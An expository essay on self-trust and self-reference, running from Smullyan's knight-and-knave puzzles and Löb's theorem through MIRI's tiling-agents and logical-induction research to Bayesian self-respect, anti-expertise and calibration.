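The logician Raymond Smullyan called agents "conceited" if they take themselves to be infallible. In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, he illustrates what can happen to them with an imaginary island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor who reasons logically and believes these rules meets a native who tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

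Let k stand for "the native is a knight". Here Bk means that the visitor believes k at some time, now or later. The dates that solved the problem of the allergy test therefore don't help, because the native's "never" covers every date. If the visitor is conceited, he can reason as follows:

| Step | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He is a knight if and only if I never believe that he is. | k ↔ ¬Bk | Rules of the island |
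| 2. If I ever believe he is a knight, he is one. | Bk → k | Conceit |
| 3. If I ever believe he is a knight, he is not one. | Bk → ¬k | Step 1 |
| 4. I will never believe he is a knight. | ¬Bk | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5. He is a knight. | k | Steps 1 and 4 |

At step 5 the visitor believes the native is a knight, which makes the native's statement false. If the rules of the island hold, the native is a knave and the visitor is wrong. The visitor would not have made this mistake without step 2.

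The visitor ends up with a false belief even if the rules don't hold, because he concludes at step 4 that he will never believe k and then believes k at step 5. His position has the form of Moore's "p, and I don't believe p". If he also has positive introspection, he believes both Bk and ¬Bk, so his beliefs are inconsistent.

A visitor who is always right but does not assume so avoids the trap. If the native were a knave, this visitor would at some point wrongly believe him to be a knight. So the native is a knight, and the visitor never finds out. An infallible agent therefore cannot be omniscient if someone can make such a remark about it.

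It is not always reasonable to follow Smullyan's advice that a visitor who hears the remark should stop believing the rules of the island. Suppose an engineer has wired a lamp in a locked room to Dr Brown's electronic notes, so that the lamp is on if and only if Brown never records a belief that it is on. If Brown records all his beliefs and has seen the wiring, he has good evidence for a sentence of the same form as step 1. A mathematical system cannot avoid such sentences. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, in the language of arithmetic, a sentence that is provably equivalent to the statement that it has no proof.

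### Believing only that one is consistent

A more cautious visitor might believe only that he will never contradict himself. Whether this is safe depends on how much he knows about his own reasoning. Smullyan sorts reasoners into types. A reasoner of type 1 believes every tautology and draws every logical conclusion from his beliefs. A reasoner of type 4 also has positive introspection, which means that whenever he believes something, he believes that he believes it. He knows that he draws these conclusions and that he has this introspection.

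| What the visitor believes about himself | What else he needs | What happens when the native speaks |
|---|---|---|
| I never believe anything false. | Type 1 | He believes something false. |
| I never believe something while believing that I don't. | Type 1, and whenever he believes p → q, he believes Bp → Bq | He does exactly this. |
| I never contradict myself. | Type 4 | He contradicts himself. |

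In the last case he reasons: "If I ever believed he was a knight, I would believe his statement that I don't believe it. By introspection I would also believe that I do believe it, which would be a contradiction, and I never contradict myself. So I will never believe he is a knight. But that is what he said, so he is a knight." He now believes k and, by introspection, Bk, although he has just concluded ¬Bk.

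Replacing "the visitor believes" with "the system proves" turns this into Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and can reason about its own proofs as a reasoner of type 4 reasons about his beliefs, cannot prove its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence asserts its own provability, instead of its unprovability as Gödel's does. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, goes further than Gödel's result. Let S be a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and let □p mean that S proves p. Löb's theorem is:

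If S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

By Löb's theorem, S proves □p → p only for sentences p that it also proves. This may be surprising, since each instance means only that p is true if S proves it.

The proof uses four facts about S:

- If S proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves that sentence.
- S proves that its provable sentences obey axiom K: □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- S proves the counterpart of positive introspection, axiom 4: □p → □□p.
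- For any sentence c there is a sentence k such that S proves k ↔ (□k → c).

Smullyan turns the proof into a story about a man with rheumatism. His doctor tells him that the baths on the island will cure him if he believes they will. The man trusts the doctor but has no evidence that he will ever believe in the cure. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." In the table, k stands for "the native is a knight", c for "the cure will work", and □ can mean either "I will believe" or "S proves".

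| Step in the man's reasoning | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He is a knight if and only if what he said is true. | k ↔ (□k → c) | Rules of the island, or the choice of k |
| 2. If I believe he is a knight, I will believe what he said. | □k → □(□k → c) | Step 1 and axiom K |
| 3. If I also believe that I believe it, I will believe in the cure. | □k → (□□k → □c) | Step 2 and axiom K |
| 4. If I believe he is a knight, I will believe that I believe it. | □k → □□k | Axiom 4 |
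| 5. If I believe he is a knight, I will believe in the cure. | □k → □c | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6. If I believe in the cure, it will work. | □c → c | The doctor, or the theorem's assumption |
| 7. If I believe he is a knight, the cure will work. | □k → c | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8. That is what he said, so he is a knight. | k | Steps 1 and 7 |
| 9. I now believe he is a knight. | □k | Step 8 |
| 10. The cure will work. | c | Steps 7 and 9 |

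The man ends up believing in the cure without any medical evidence for it, based only on the assurance that this belief would be true if he came to hold it.

If S could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove □p → p where p is "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system of this strength therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Since S can also prove that 0 is not 1, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in S to the claim that S is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem follows as a special case.

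In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only when he believes p. Smullyan later considers a reasoner of type 4 who knows he is modest. If this reasoner is also consistent, and believes everything he believes he believes, then he can never decide whether he is consistent. If he believed he was consistent, Löb's argument would lead him to a contradiction. If he believed he was inconsistent, he would believe that he believed a contradiction, and so would believe the contradiction too.

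None of this is a reason to doubt that arithmetic is consistent. Smullyan dismisses as nonsense a popular writer's claim that Gödel's theorem prevents us from ever knowing that it is. Mathematicians can prove the consistency of arithmetic by methods that go beyond it. A proof within arithmetic would give little assurance anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Löb's theorem also does not rule out the track-record arguments that Alston defended, because a good track record makes reliability probable without proving it.

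### Logics that collapse

Löb's proof uses axioms K and 4, the rule that the agent believes every theorem, and a self-referential sentence. KD45, the standard logic of belief, contains all of these except the sentence. Ahrenbach adds it, and finds that KD45 and three other well-known logics become contradictory:

| Logic | Subject | Source of positive introspection | Principle that conflicts with Löb's theorem |
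|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Follows from negative introspection and Truth | Truth: whatever the agent knows is true |
| Hintikka's S4 | Knowledge | An axiom | Truth |
| Kraus and Lehmann's logic | Knowledge and belief | Follows from other axioms | Truth for knowledge, consistency for belief |
| KD45 | Belief | An axiom | Consistency: the agent never believes a contradiction |

In KD45 the collapse takes three steps. By axiom D, the agent does not believe that 0 = 1. Since it believes every theorem, it believes that it does not believe that 0 = 1, and hence that if it believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it then believes that 0 = 1, which contradicts axiom D. Positive introspection and the agent's belief in its own consistency are enough to produce this contradiction. Giving up negative introspection, the axiom that made the agent conceited, therefore does not help.

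A defender of these logics could exclude self-referential sentences from the language. Ahrenbach replies that the logics would then not describe human beings, who can think about sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2." He adds that logicians already accept self-reference when they define common knowledge of p as "p, and everybody knows this sentence". This example supports him less than it seems to, because logicians have added common knowledge to S5 without contradiction. Its definition, unlike Gödel's and Löb's sentences, does not make the truth of a sentence depend on someone's failure to know it.

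Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, which differ in a single axiom. In both, whatever an agent knows is true, it believes whatever it knows, and it never believes a contradiction. Each adds a condition on belief:

- Reasonable Belief: Bp → ¬B¬Kp. The agent believes p only if it does not believe that it fails to know p.
- Supported Belief: Bp → ¬K¬Kp. The agent believes p only if it does not know that it fails to know p. This condition is weaker.

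Both logics give up positive and negative introspection, for knowledge as well as belief. Dr Adams could believe that the patient has an embolism and have no opinion on whether she believes it. Ahrenbach also rejects a stronger condition, that whenever an agent believes something, it also believes that it knows it. The condition would bring back positive introspection, and he thinks a cautious agent should not be so sure of itself anyway.

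The replacements block Löb's proof, but a shorter argument, known as the knower paradox, still applies to them. Let k be equivalent to "the agent does not know k". If the agent knew k, then k would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know k, and k is therefore true. But this reasoning proves k, and the agent knows every theorem, so it knows k, which is a contradiction. The argument uses only the Truth axiom and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, both of which Ahrenbach keeps, and it does not require introspection. His treatment of belief avoids the paradox because beliefs can be false, but his treatment of knowledge is inconsistent, as S5 is, for an agent that can form this sentence.

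Another option is to keep Löb's theorem and give up Truth, as provability logic does. This is the logic of what a system such as S can prove about its own proofs. Ahrenbach mentions its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Programs that can read each other's code can use Löb's theorem to prove that they will both cooperate. Ahrenbach does not recommend provability logic as a logic of knowledge, because almost all philosophers hold that people can know only truths.

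### Approving a successor

These results matter only to an agent that needs a proof of its own soundness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such an agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. Their agent is an AI system that can rewrite its own program or build a successor. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

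In the most straightforward version, the agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. The difficulty then arises as follows:

1. The agent does nothing unless it can prove in S that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses S.
3. It cannot predict everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in S that each of its actions is safe.
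4. To approve the successor, it must therefore prove in S that if S proves an action safe, the action is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only about actions that S already proves safe.

The agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent doesn't have to suspect the successor of any fault, since the problem also arises if the "successor" is the agent itself tomorrow.

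An agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system. Let S₀ be arithmetic, let S₁ be S₀ with the added axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true, and continue in the same way to S₂ and S₃. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, and so on down to S₀, which cannot prove the soundness of any system in the series. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky describes this loss of strength from one generation to the next as the undesirable result of the obvious design.

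The obstacle arises only if an agent demands proof. Few people would demand a proof of their own soundness before relying on what they will conclude tomorrow. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be able to trust its successor to a high degree, if it can have coherent credences about its own credences.

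### Knowing one's credences within a margin

Self-reference causes trouble for credences too. Consider the sentence w, "Your credence in this sentence is below 0.3." If an agent has credence below 0.3 in w and knows it, it can see that w is true and should raise its credence to 1. If it has credence 0.3 or more and knows it, it can see that w is false and should lower its credence to 0. An agent that always knows its exact credences can never settle on one for w.

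Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents as a loophole in a famous theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. Christiano and his co-authors showed that a language can nevertheless contain its own probability function, P, if the agent's knowledge of its credences has a margin of error. Their principle is that for all numbers a and b:

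If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The margin can be arbitrarily small but not zero. In Yudkowsky's explanation, the agent has credence 0.3 in w. It is certain that this credence is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but does not know which side of 0.3 it is on. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its credence is slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly above. Since w is true only if the credence is below 0.3, a credence of 0.3 in w is exactly right.

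The agent loses very little self-knowledge this way. Dr Adams, who was certain that her credence in the allergy was exactly 0.10, would be certain only that it was between, say, 0.0999 and 0.1001. But the result does not yet give an agent a way to trust its successor. Christiano and his co-authors proved that suitable credences exist but did not show how to compute them. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

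According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a result on the AI Alignment Forum, an agent whose credences are coherent and obey the principle must assign probability 0 to the claim that they are coherent and obey a version of the principle stated in its own language. This is stricter than Gödel's theorem in one way, because a system that cannot prove its own consistency need not deny it.

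### Logical induction

The laws of probability also assume that an agent has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from mathematics alone, so an agent whose credences obey these laws must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit would more sensibly have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7.

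*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical claims, including claims about its own credences, and improves them over time. It treats each credence as a price. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so an agent with credence 0.6 will buy or sell a share for 60 cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved claims, and the agent sets new prices. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the agent kept underpricing some easily recognized class of theorems, a trader could buy shares in them and profit as they were proved.

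*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, describes what follows from this single requirement. A logical inductor estimates its own current credences with a shrinking margin of error. Given a series of sentences like w, one for each day, it assigns them credences that approach 0.3, as in Christiano's solution, but by a method that a computer can carry out.

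A logical inductor can also form a reasonable opinion about whether its theorem prover is consistent. If the prover is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it will produce no contradiction within any specified computable number of steps. The inductor's credence that the prover will never produce one stays below 1, because the prover cannot prove this. If the prover cannot disprove it either, the credence also settles above 0. The inductor can thus at least have a credence about its prover's consistency, whereas Smullyan's modest reasoner remained undecided about his own.

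The inductor's trust in its own later judgement requires more care. An obvious way to express it, similar to Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, is:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, at least approximately.

In words, if the agent learned that its later credence in φ would be above p, its current credence in φ would be at least about p. This fails for the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below p". An agent that learned that its later credence in this sentence would be above p could infer that the sentence was false and that its later credence would be too high, so its current credence would be near 0.

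Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the information about the later credence. Their self-trust theorem is:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)]

- Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n.
- f(n) is a later day, and P_f(n)(φₙ) is the credence it will have in φₙ on that day.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind works like a dimmer switch. It is 0 if the later credence is at most pₙ, and it rises steadily to 1 as the credence goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, where δₙ is a small positive number.
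- ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

The sentences φₙ and the numbers pₙ and δₙ can change from day to day, but an efficient program must be able to generate them. In words, the theorem is roughly: "Supposing I will later be more than p confident of φ, I am now at least about p confident of it, as long as I don't measure my later confidence too precisely."

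Suppose that p is 0.90 and δ is 0.02, and that the inductor considers three later credences possible:

| Later credence in φ | Probability today | Value of Ind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

The expected value of Ind is 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.45. The right side is 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.405, so the left side should be at least about 0.405. Dividing by 0.45 again gives a credence of at least about 0.90, now with each case weighted by how far the switch is on. The troublesome sentence does not violate the inequality, because the inductor's later credence in it will be very close to p, which leaves the switch almost off and both sides close to 0.

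This trust is stronger than the condition in another of the theorems, which requires only that an agent expect its credence to stay the same on average. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in φ and is sure that its later credence will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. It expects a later credence of 0.5 on average, so it meets the weaker condition, but it thinks its later self will be completely wrong. With p at 0.90, the left side of the self-trust theorem would be 0 and the right side 0.45, so a logical inductor cannot keep expecting its later credences to be wrong in this way.

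Because the theorem describes the long run, it allows an inductor to distrust its later self badly on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect, and that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently. An inductor also does not make decisions, so the theorem does not show whether an agent would let its later self act freely.

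### When an agent leaves its later decisions alone

Demski and colleagues study that question with a practical definition of trust. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. Suppose Adams will decide on a treatment tomorrow, but tonight she could write an irrevocable order that fixes the treatment. If she sees no advantage in writing it, she trusts tomorrow's Adams in this sense. Properties tile if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

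Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and judge actions by their initial credences rather than their updated ones. In the standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. An agent that expects to refuse after heads therefore has a reason to bind itself in advance, whereas an updateless agent will pay without doing so.

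Demski and colleagues prove three main theorems. In the simplest, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every observation it might make. They assume Policy Fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust. Demski and colleagues want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, under which an agent should be able to trust a later self whose actions it cannot predict.

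Their other theorems concern an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of what it pressed before. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that it presses red on the other occasion is r, pressing red has an expected value of 5r dollars and pressing green 10(1 − r) dollars. It will press red whenever r is above 2/3, even though pressing green both times would earn more.

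The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination, the condition that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the action the agent takes. Together with Policy Fairness, this implies that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weak, writing that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and not because of anything about how it decides.

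Their third theorem replaces this assumption with five others. Applied to Adams, they are:

| Assumption | What it means for Adams |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A binding order fixes exactly one other decision, and cannot force her to write further binding orders. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Binding herself to a treatment is worth as much as writing an order that only looks binding and then choosing that treatment anyway. |
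| Faith in Joint Argmax | She values "whichever treatment belongs to the best combination of tonight's and tomorrow's decisions" at least as highly as the best combination she can name. |
| Action Coordination | She is certain that the treatment that looks best on its own is also the one in the best combination. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | She is certain that she will choose whichever treatment has the highest expected value. |

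The proof compares the binding order with deciding tomorrow. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the binding order is worth no more than the best combination she can name. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that combination is worth no more than whichever treatment belongs to the best combination. By Action Coordination, this treatment will also look best on its own, and by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she will choose it. She therefore gains nothing by binding herself.

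Adams can follow this reasoning without knowing which treatment she will choose, so the theorem comes much closer to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Knowledge of Decision Procedure is also a strong assumption. If Adams expects to be awake all night, she may doubt that she will choose the best treatment tomorrow, and the theorem then gives her no reason to leave the decision open. The theorem also shows only that she does not strictly prefer to bind herself, so she might be indifferent and write the order anyway.

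The third theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which again raises the problems of self-reference. Demski and colleagues note that Christiano's framework could handle these but is not computationally feasible. They would rather build on logical induction, which is computable but fits badly with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent judges all its actions by its initial credences, and a logical inductor's initial credences can be almost anything because it has done little computation at that point. They conjecture that further conditions on the inductor's credences would allow a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one.

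## Coherence and doubt about one's own credences

A logical inductor comes to trust its later credences in the long run, but the sleepless doctor has to decide whether to trust a credence she has tonight. Her record gives her reason to think it is too high. But if her credences obey the laws of probability and she knows what they are, she has almost no way to express this doubt.

### Self-Respect

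Let q be "the patient has an embolism", and suppose that the doctor has credence 0.90 in q. Only 70 per cent of the diagnoses she makes with this credence when short of sleep are correct. She might therefore try to adopt the conditional credence

Cr(q | Cr(q) = 0.90) = 0.70.

In words, on the supposition that her credence in an embolism is 0.90, her credence in an embolism is 0.70. This violates a principle called Self-Respect, which requires that for every x

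Cr(q | Cr(q) = x) = x.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, derives the principle from coherence and two assumptions about self-knowledge. Under Confidence, the agent is always either certain that she has a given credence or certain that she does not. Under Accuracy, these certainties are correct. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Cr(q | Cr(q) = x) = y. The aim is to show that y = x.
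2. This conditional credence exists only if she gives some credence to "Cr(q) = x". By Confidence, she must then be certain of it.
3. Supposing something she is already certain of changes none of her credences, so y = Cr(q).
4. By Accuracy, her credence in q really is x. So y = x.

Like the proof that a KD45 agent takes itself to be infallible, this derivation does not depend on the doctor's track record.

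### Anti-expertise

Roy Sorensen studied a more extreme form of self-doubt. An agent is an anti-expert about p if it believes p when p is false and does not believe p when p is true:

(Bp ∧ ¬p) ∨ (¬Bp ∧ p)

If the rules of Smullyan's island hold, the visitor is an anti-expert on whether the native is a knight. Sorensen argued that a consistent agent that knows what it believes cannot believe that it is an anti-expert. His argument has two cases.

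- The agent believes p. Then it also believes that it believes p. The first half of the formula requires p to be false and the second requires the agent not to believe p, so its beliefs rule out both.
- The agent does not believe p. Then it believes that it does not, which rules out the first half. To accept the formula, it would have to accept the second half, "p, and I don't believe p". Moore's paradox rules this out.

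Milder doubts are limited in a similar way. Suppose that the doctor has credence above 0.99 in q. Say that she is "badly wrong" about q if her credence is above 0.99 and q is false, or below 0.01 and q is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether she could be more than 5 per cent confident that she is badly wrong. She knows that her credence is above 0.99, so she gives no credence to the second kind of error. She would be making the first kind only if q were false, and her credence in that is below 0.01. Her total credence in being badly wrong is therefore below 0.01. Lowering her credence in q to 0.94 would not make the doubt coherent, because she would then know that her credence was outside both ranges in which she could be badly wrong.

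Slightly imperfect self-knowledge makes little difference. An agent could be more than 5 per cent confident that she was badly wrong only if she were more than 4 per cent confident that her credence in q was below 0.01, even though it is actually above 0.99.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove more general limits on how mistaken an agent can reasonably think it is about a whole subject. They assume that the agent is coherent, certain of its own credences and reasonably accurate about them, and they measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. An agent with credence x in a proposition expects an inaccuracy of x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.25. Someone with no opinions on the subject, who gave credence 0.5 to everything, would score exactly 0.25, so the agent can never expect to do worse than that person.

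### Revising until the doubt no longer applies

Egan and Elga use the example of a geologist, Professor X, to illustrate how an agent should respond to such evidence. She examines Professor Z's record and finds that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She can reasonably conclude that Z is an anti-expert. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga advise her to change her opinions about geology until she is no longer an anti-expert, though she may still believe that she used to be one.

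They treat ordinary unreliability differently from anti-reliability, the tendency to go positively wrong. Their example of ordinary unreliability is a teacher with growing evidence that his memory is failing. He thinks a student's name is Sarah, then overhears someone calling her Kate. The table is based on the assumption that he was 20 times as likely to hear this if her name is not Sarah.

| | Credence in "Sarah" before | Credence in "Sarah" after |
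|---|---|---|
| He ignores the evidence about his memory | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| He has taken it into account | 0.90 | 0.31 |

Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt, objects that this calculation starts too late. It shows how a less confident teacher should respond to hearing "Kate", but not why evidence about his memory should have lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.90. Professor X has a similar problem. If she thinks only that she used to be an anti-expert, Roush argues, she has no reason to change the opinions she has now. Roush concludes that a self-doubting agent has three options, all of them bad:

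- It can ascribe unreliability to itself, which gives it a reason to revise but makes it incoherent.
- It can stay coherent and revise without a reason.
- It can stay coherent and not revise, which means ignoring the evidence.

The teacher may be able to avoid this problem by treating the fact that "Sarah" comes to mind as a reading, like the one on Roxanne's fuel gauge, and asking how often such readings have been right lately. If they have been right nine times in ten, he has a reason to adopt credence 0.90 without having to think that his current credence is wrong. This works because a name that comes to mind is not itself a credence. It would be harder for the doctor, who would have to treat her own interpretation of the laboratory results as a mere symptom of how her mind is working, and set aside what the results show. Roush has proposed a separate rule for recalibrating credences in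 such cases.

### Evidence that conflicts with coherence

Some philosophers think that evidence against oneself can be strong enough to justify breaking the rules of consistency or coherence. Earl Conee described a brain physiologist who knows that a person's "N-fibres" will all fire if and only if the person, on first considering whether they will, judges that they won't. When he first considers his own N-fibres, either judgement he makes will be false. Sorensen's example is a student who studies only if he is not sure of passing, and passes only if he studies.

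Sorensen denied that anyone could have sufficient evidence for believing "p is true if and only if I don't believe it". Tal and Silva find this implausible in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, and the physiologist's case supports them. He could test thousands of other people, and would then need a reason to think he was an exception.

Conee advises suspending judgement, and his example is Galileo, who is considering the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". While Galileo suspends judgement he can see that the sentence is true, but he would make it false by believing it. Conee holds that a person can have evidence that establishes a proposition without having sufficient reason to accept it, because reasons for belief have to do with gaining knowledge, and Galileo could not gain any by accepting this sentence. This advice saves Galileo from a false belief,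 but it leaves his belief set no longer closed under logical consequence. He believes that the sentence is true if and only if he does not believe it, and he believes that he does not believe it. Together these imply the sentence, which he does not believe.

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, makes a similar case about credences. Suppose I have proved a theorem, T, and checked the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells me that a friend of ours has been putting a drug in people's coffee that causes errors of reasoning in 99 per cent of those who take it. Most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms, and my palms are sweaty. I should give some credence to the possibility that a mistake has led me to believe T falsely, and therefore some credence to not-T. But T is a truth of logic, and the laws of probability require credence 1 in it.

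One could reply that a valid proof of T also proves that I have not come to believe T falsely. Christensen answers that this reasoning would let someone dismiss even the news about Jocko. The same reasoning would let me prove 10,000 theorems, be certain each time that I had made no mistake, and conclude that I was extraordinarily good at proving theorems, much as Roxanne concluded that her gauge was reliable.

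Christensen thinks three ideals conflict here: an agent's credences should be coherent, fit its evidence, and reflect its view of its own reliability. He still regards coherence as an ideal, but thinks the other two can outweigh it. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, goes further for agents like us, describing cases in which people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts.

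Jocko's drug shows that coherence can conflict with reasonable doubt about logic, but the doctor's diagnosis is not a truth of logic, so she can lower her credence in an embolism from 0.90 to 0.70 and still be coherent. She would be incoherent if she kept it at 0.90, knew that she had done so, and thought it too high.

### Less than perfect self-knowledge

Christensen also rejects Confidence, one of the two assumptions behind Self-Respect. Even an agent with flawless introspection would need evidence that it was flawless, and no evidence could justify certainty of this. Without Confidence, Self-Respect can fail. Suppose psychologists tell me that I, like most people brought up in my culture, probably have a credence of about 0.0001 that I am the Messiah. I doubt that I have this credence, but I accept that I might. Millions of people would share it, so supposing that I have it, my credence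 that I am the Messiah should still be less than one in a million.

There is also a betting argument for Self-Respect. If someone violates the principle, a bookmaker who knows her credences can offer her bets that each seem fair to her but together are certain to lose her money. Christensen replies that some of these bets are about her own credences. The bookmaker is sure to win only because he knows her credences and she doesn't, so her loss is no sign of irrationality.

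Giving up Confidence does not help much when the agent is fairly sure that she has the credence she distrusts. In another of Christensen's examples, a person has credence 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny and is 90 per cent sure that this is her credence. She suspects that she is too optimistic, so her credence in sunshine, conditional on her having credence 0.8 in it, is 0.6. Coherence requires her credence in sunshine to be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, but it is 0.8, so she is incoherent. The doctor is in much the same position, because she has a good idea of how confident she is in her diagnosis.

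Christensen argues that this restriction has little to do with the first person. Suppose my wife's credence in sunshine is also 0.8, I am 90 per cent sure of this, and I think she is too optimistic by the same amount. My own credence must again be between 0.54 and 0.64. If it is close to hers, I am incoherent, whether or not I have noticed that we agree. In both cases the mistake is to ignore something one considers evidence about the weather.

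### Certain of being calibrated

Now suppose the doctor makes one diagnosis a day, gives it a credence, and learns whether it was correct before she makes the next. She selects a set of days by any rule that lets her decide whether to include a day before she learns its result. She might choose days when her credence was close to 0.9, or days after a sleepless night. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that she must give credence 1 to the claim that, if she selects infinitely many days, the difference between the share of correct diagnoses on those days and her average credence in them will shrink towards zero.

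The theorem makes several assumptions:

- All her credences come from one probability function, which she updates only by conditionalization.
- She forgets nothing.
- She learns each result before her next forecast.
- Her credences are countably additive, which means that her credence that some item on an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of her credences in the items.

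The proof relies on the fact that, by her own credences, each day's error has an expected value of 0 whatever happened before, so the errors cancel out in the long run. It assumes nothing about medicine or her skill as a doctor. For example, if she knows that she will have credence 0.90 in each of her next 10,000 diagnoses, she must regard them as independent tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. She should then be more than 99 per cent sure that between 8,900 and 9,100 will be correct.

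Suppose that only 7,000 are correct. The doctor cannot coherently have credence 0.90 in the next diagnosis and then lower it to 0.70 because of her record, since she already knew her record when she arrived at 0.90. A coherent doctor could have started with credences that fell towards 0.70 as her errors mounted, but then she would not have kept giving her diagnoses credence 0.90.

Dawid found his own result troubling, because few forecasters are well calibrated in practice and he thought it wrong to give credence 0 to miscalibration when it could easily happen. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities like a computer program for diagnosing patients, which doctors use while it seems to work and change when its predictions clearly fail. He admitted that this was incoherent and might not improve their calibration. He also wondered whether some coherent set of credences could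 be adjusted in light of its own record so well that it would always be calibrated. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can.

In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem and did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable. But he doubted that anyone could meet the theorem's assumptions, because a forecaster would have to anticipate every future discovery and decide beforehand how it would affect her. He also stressed how little coherence guarantees. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

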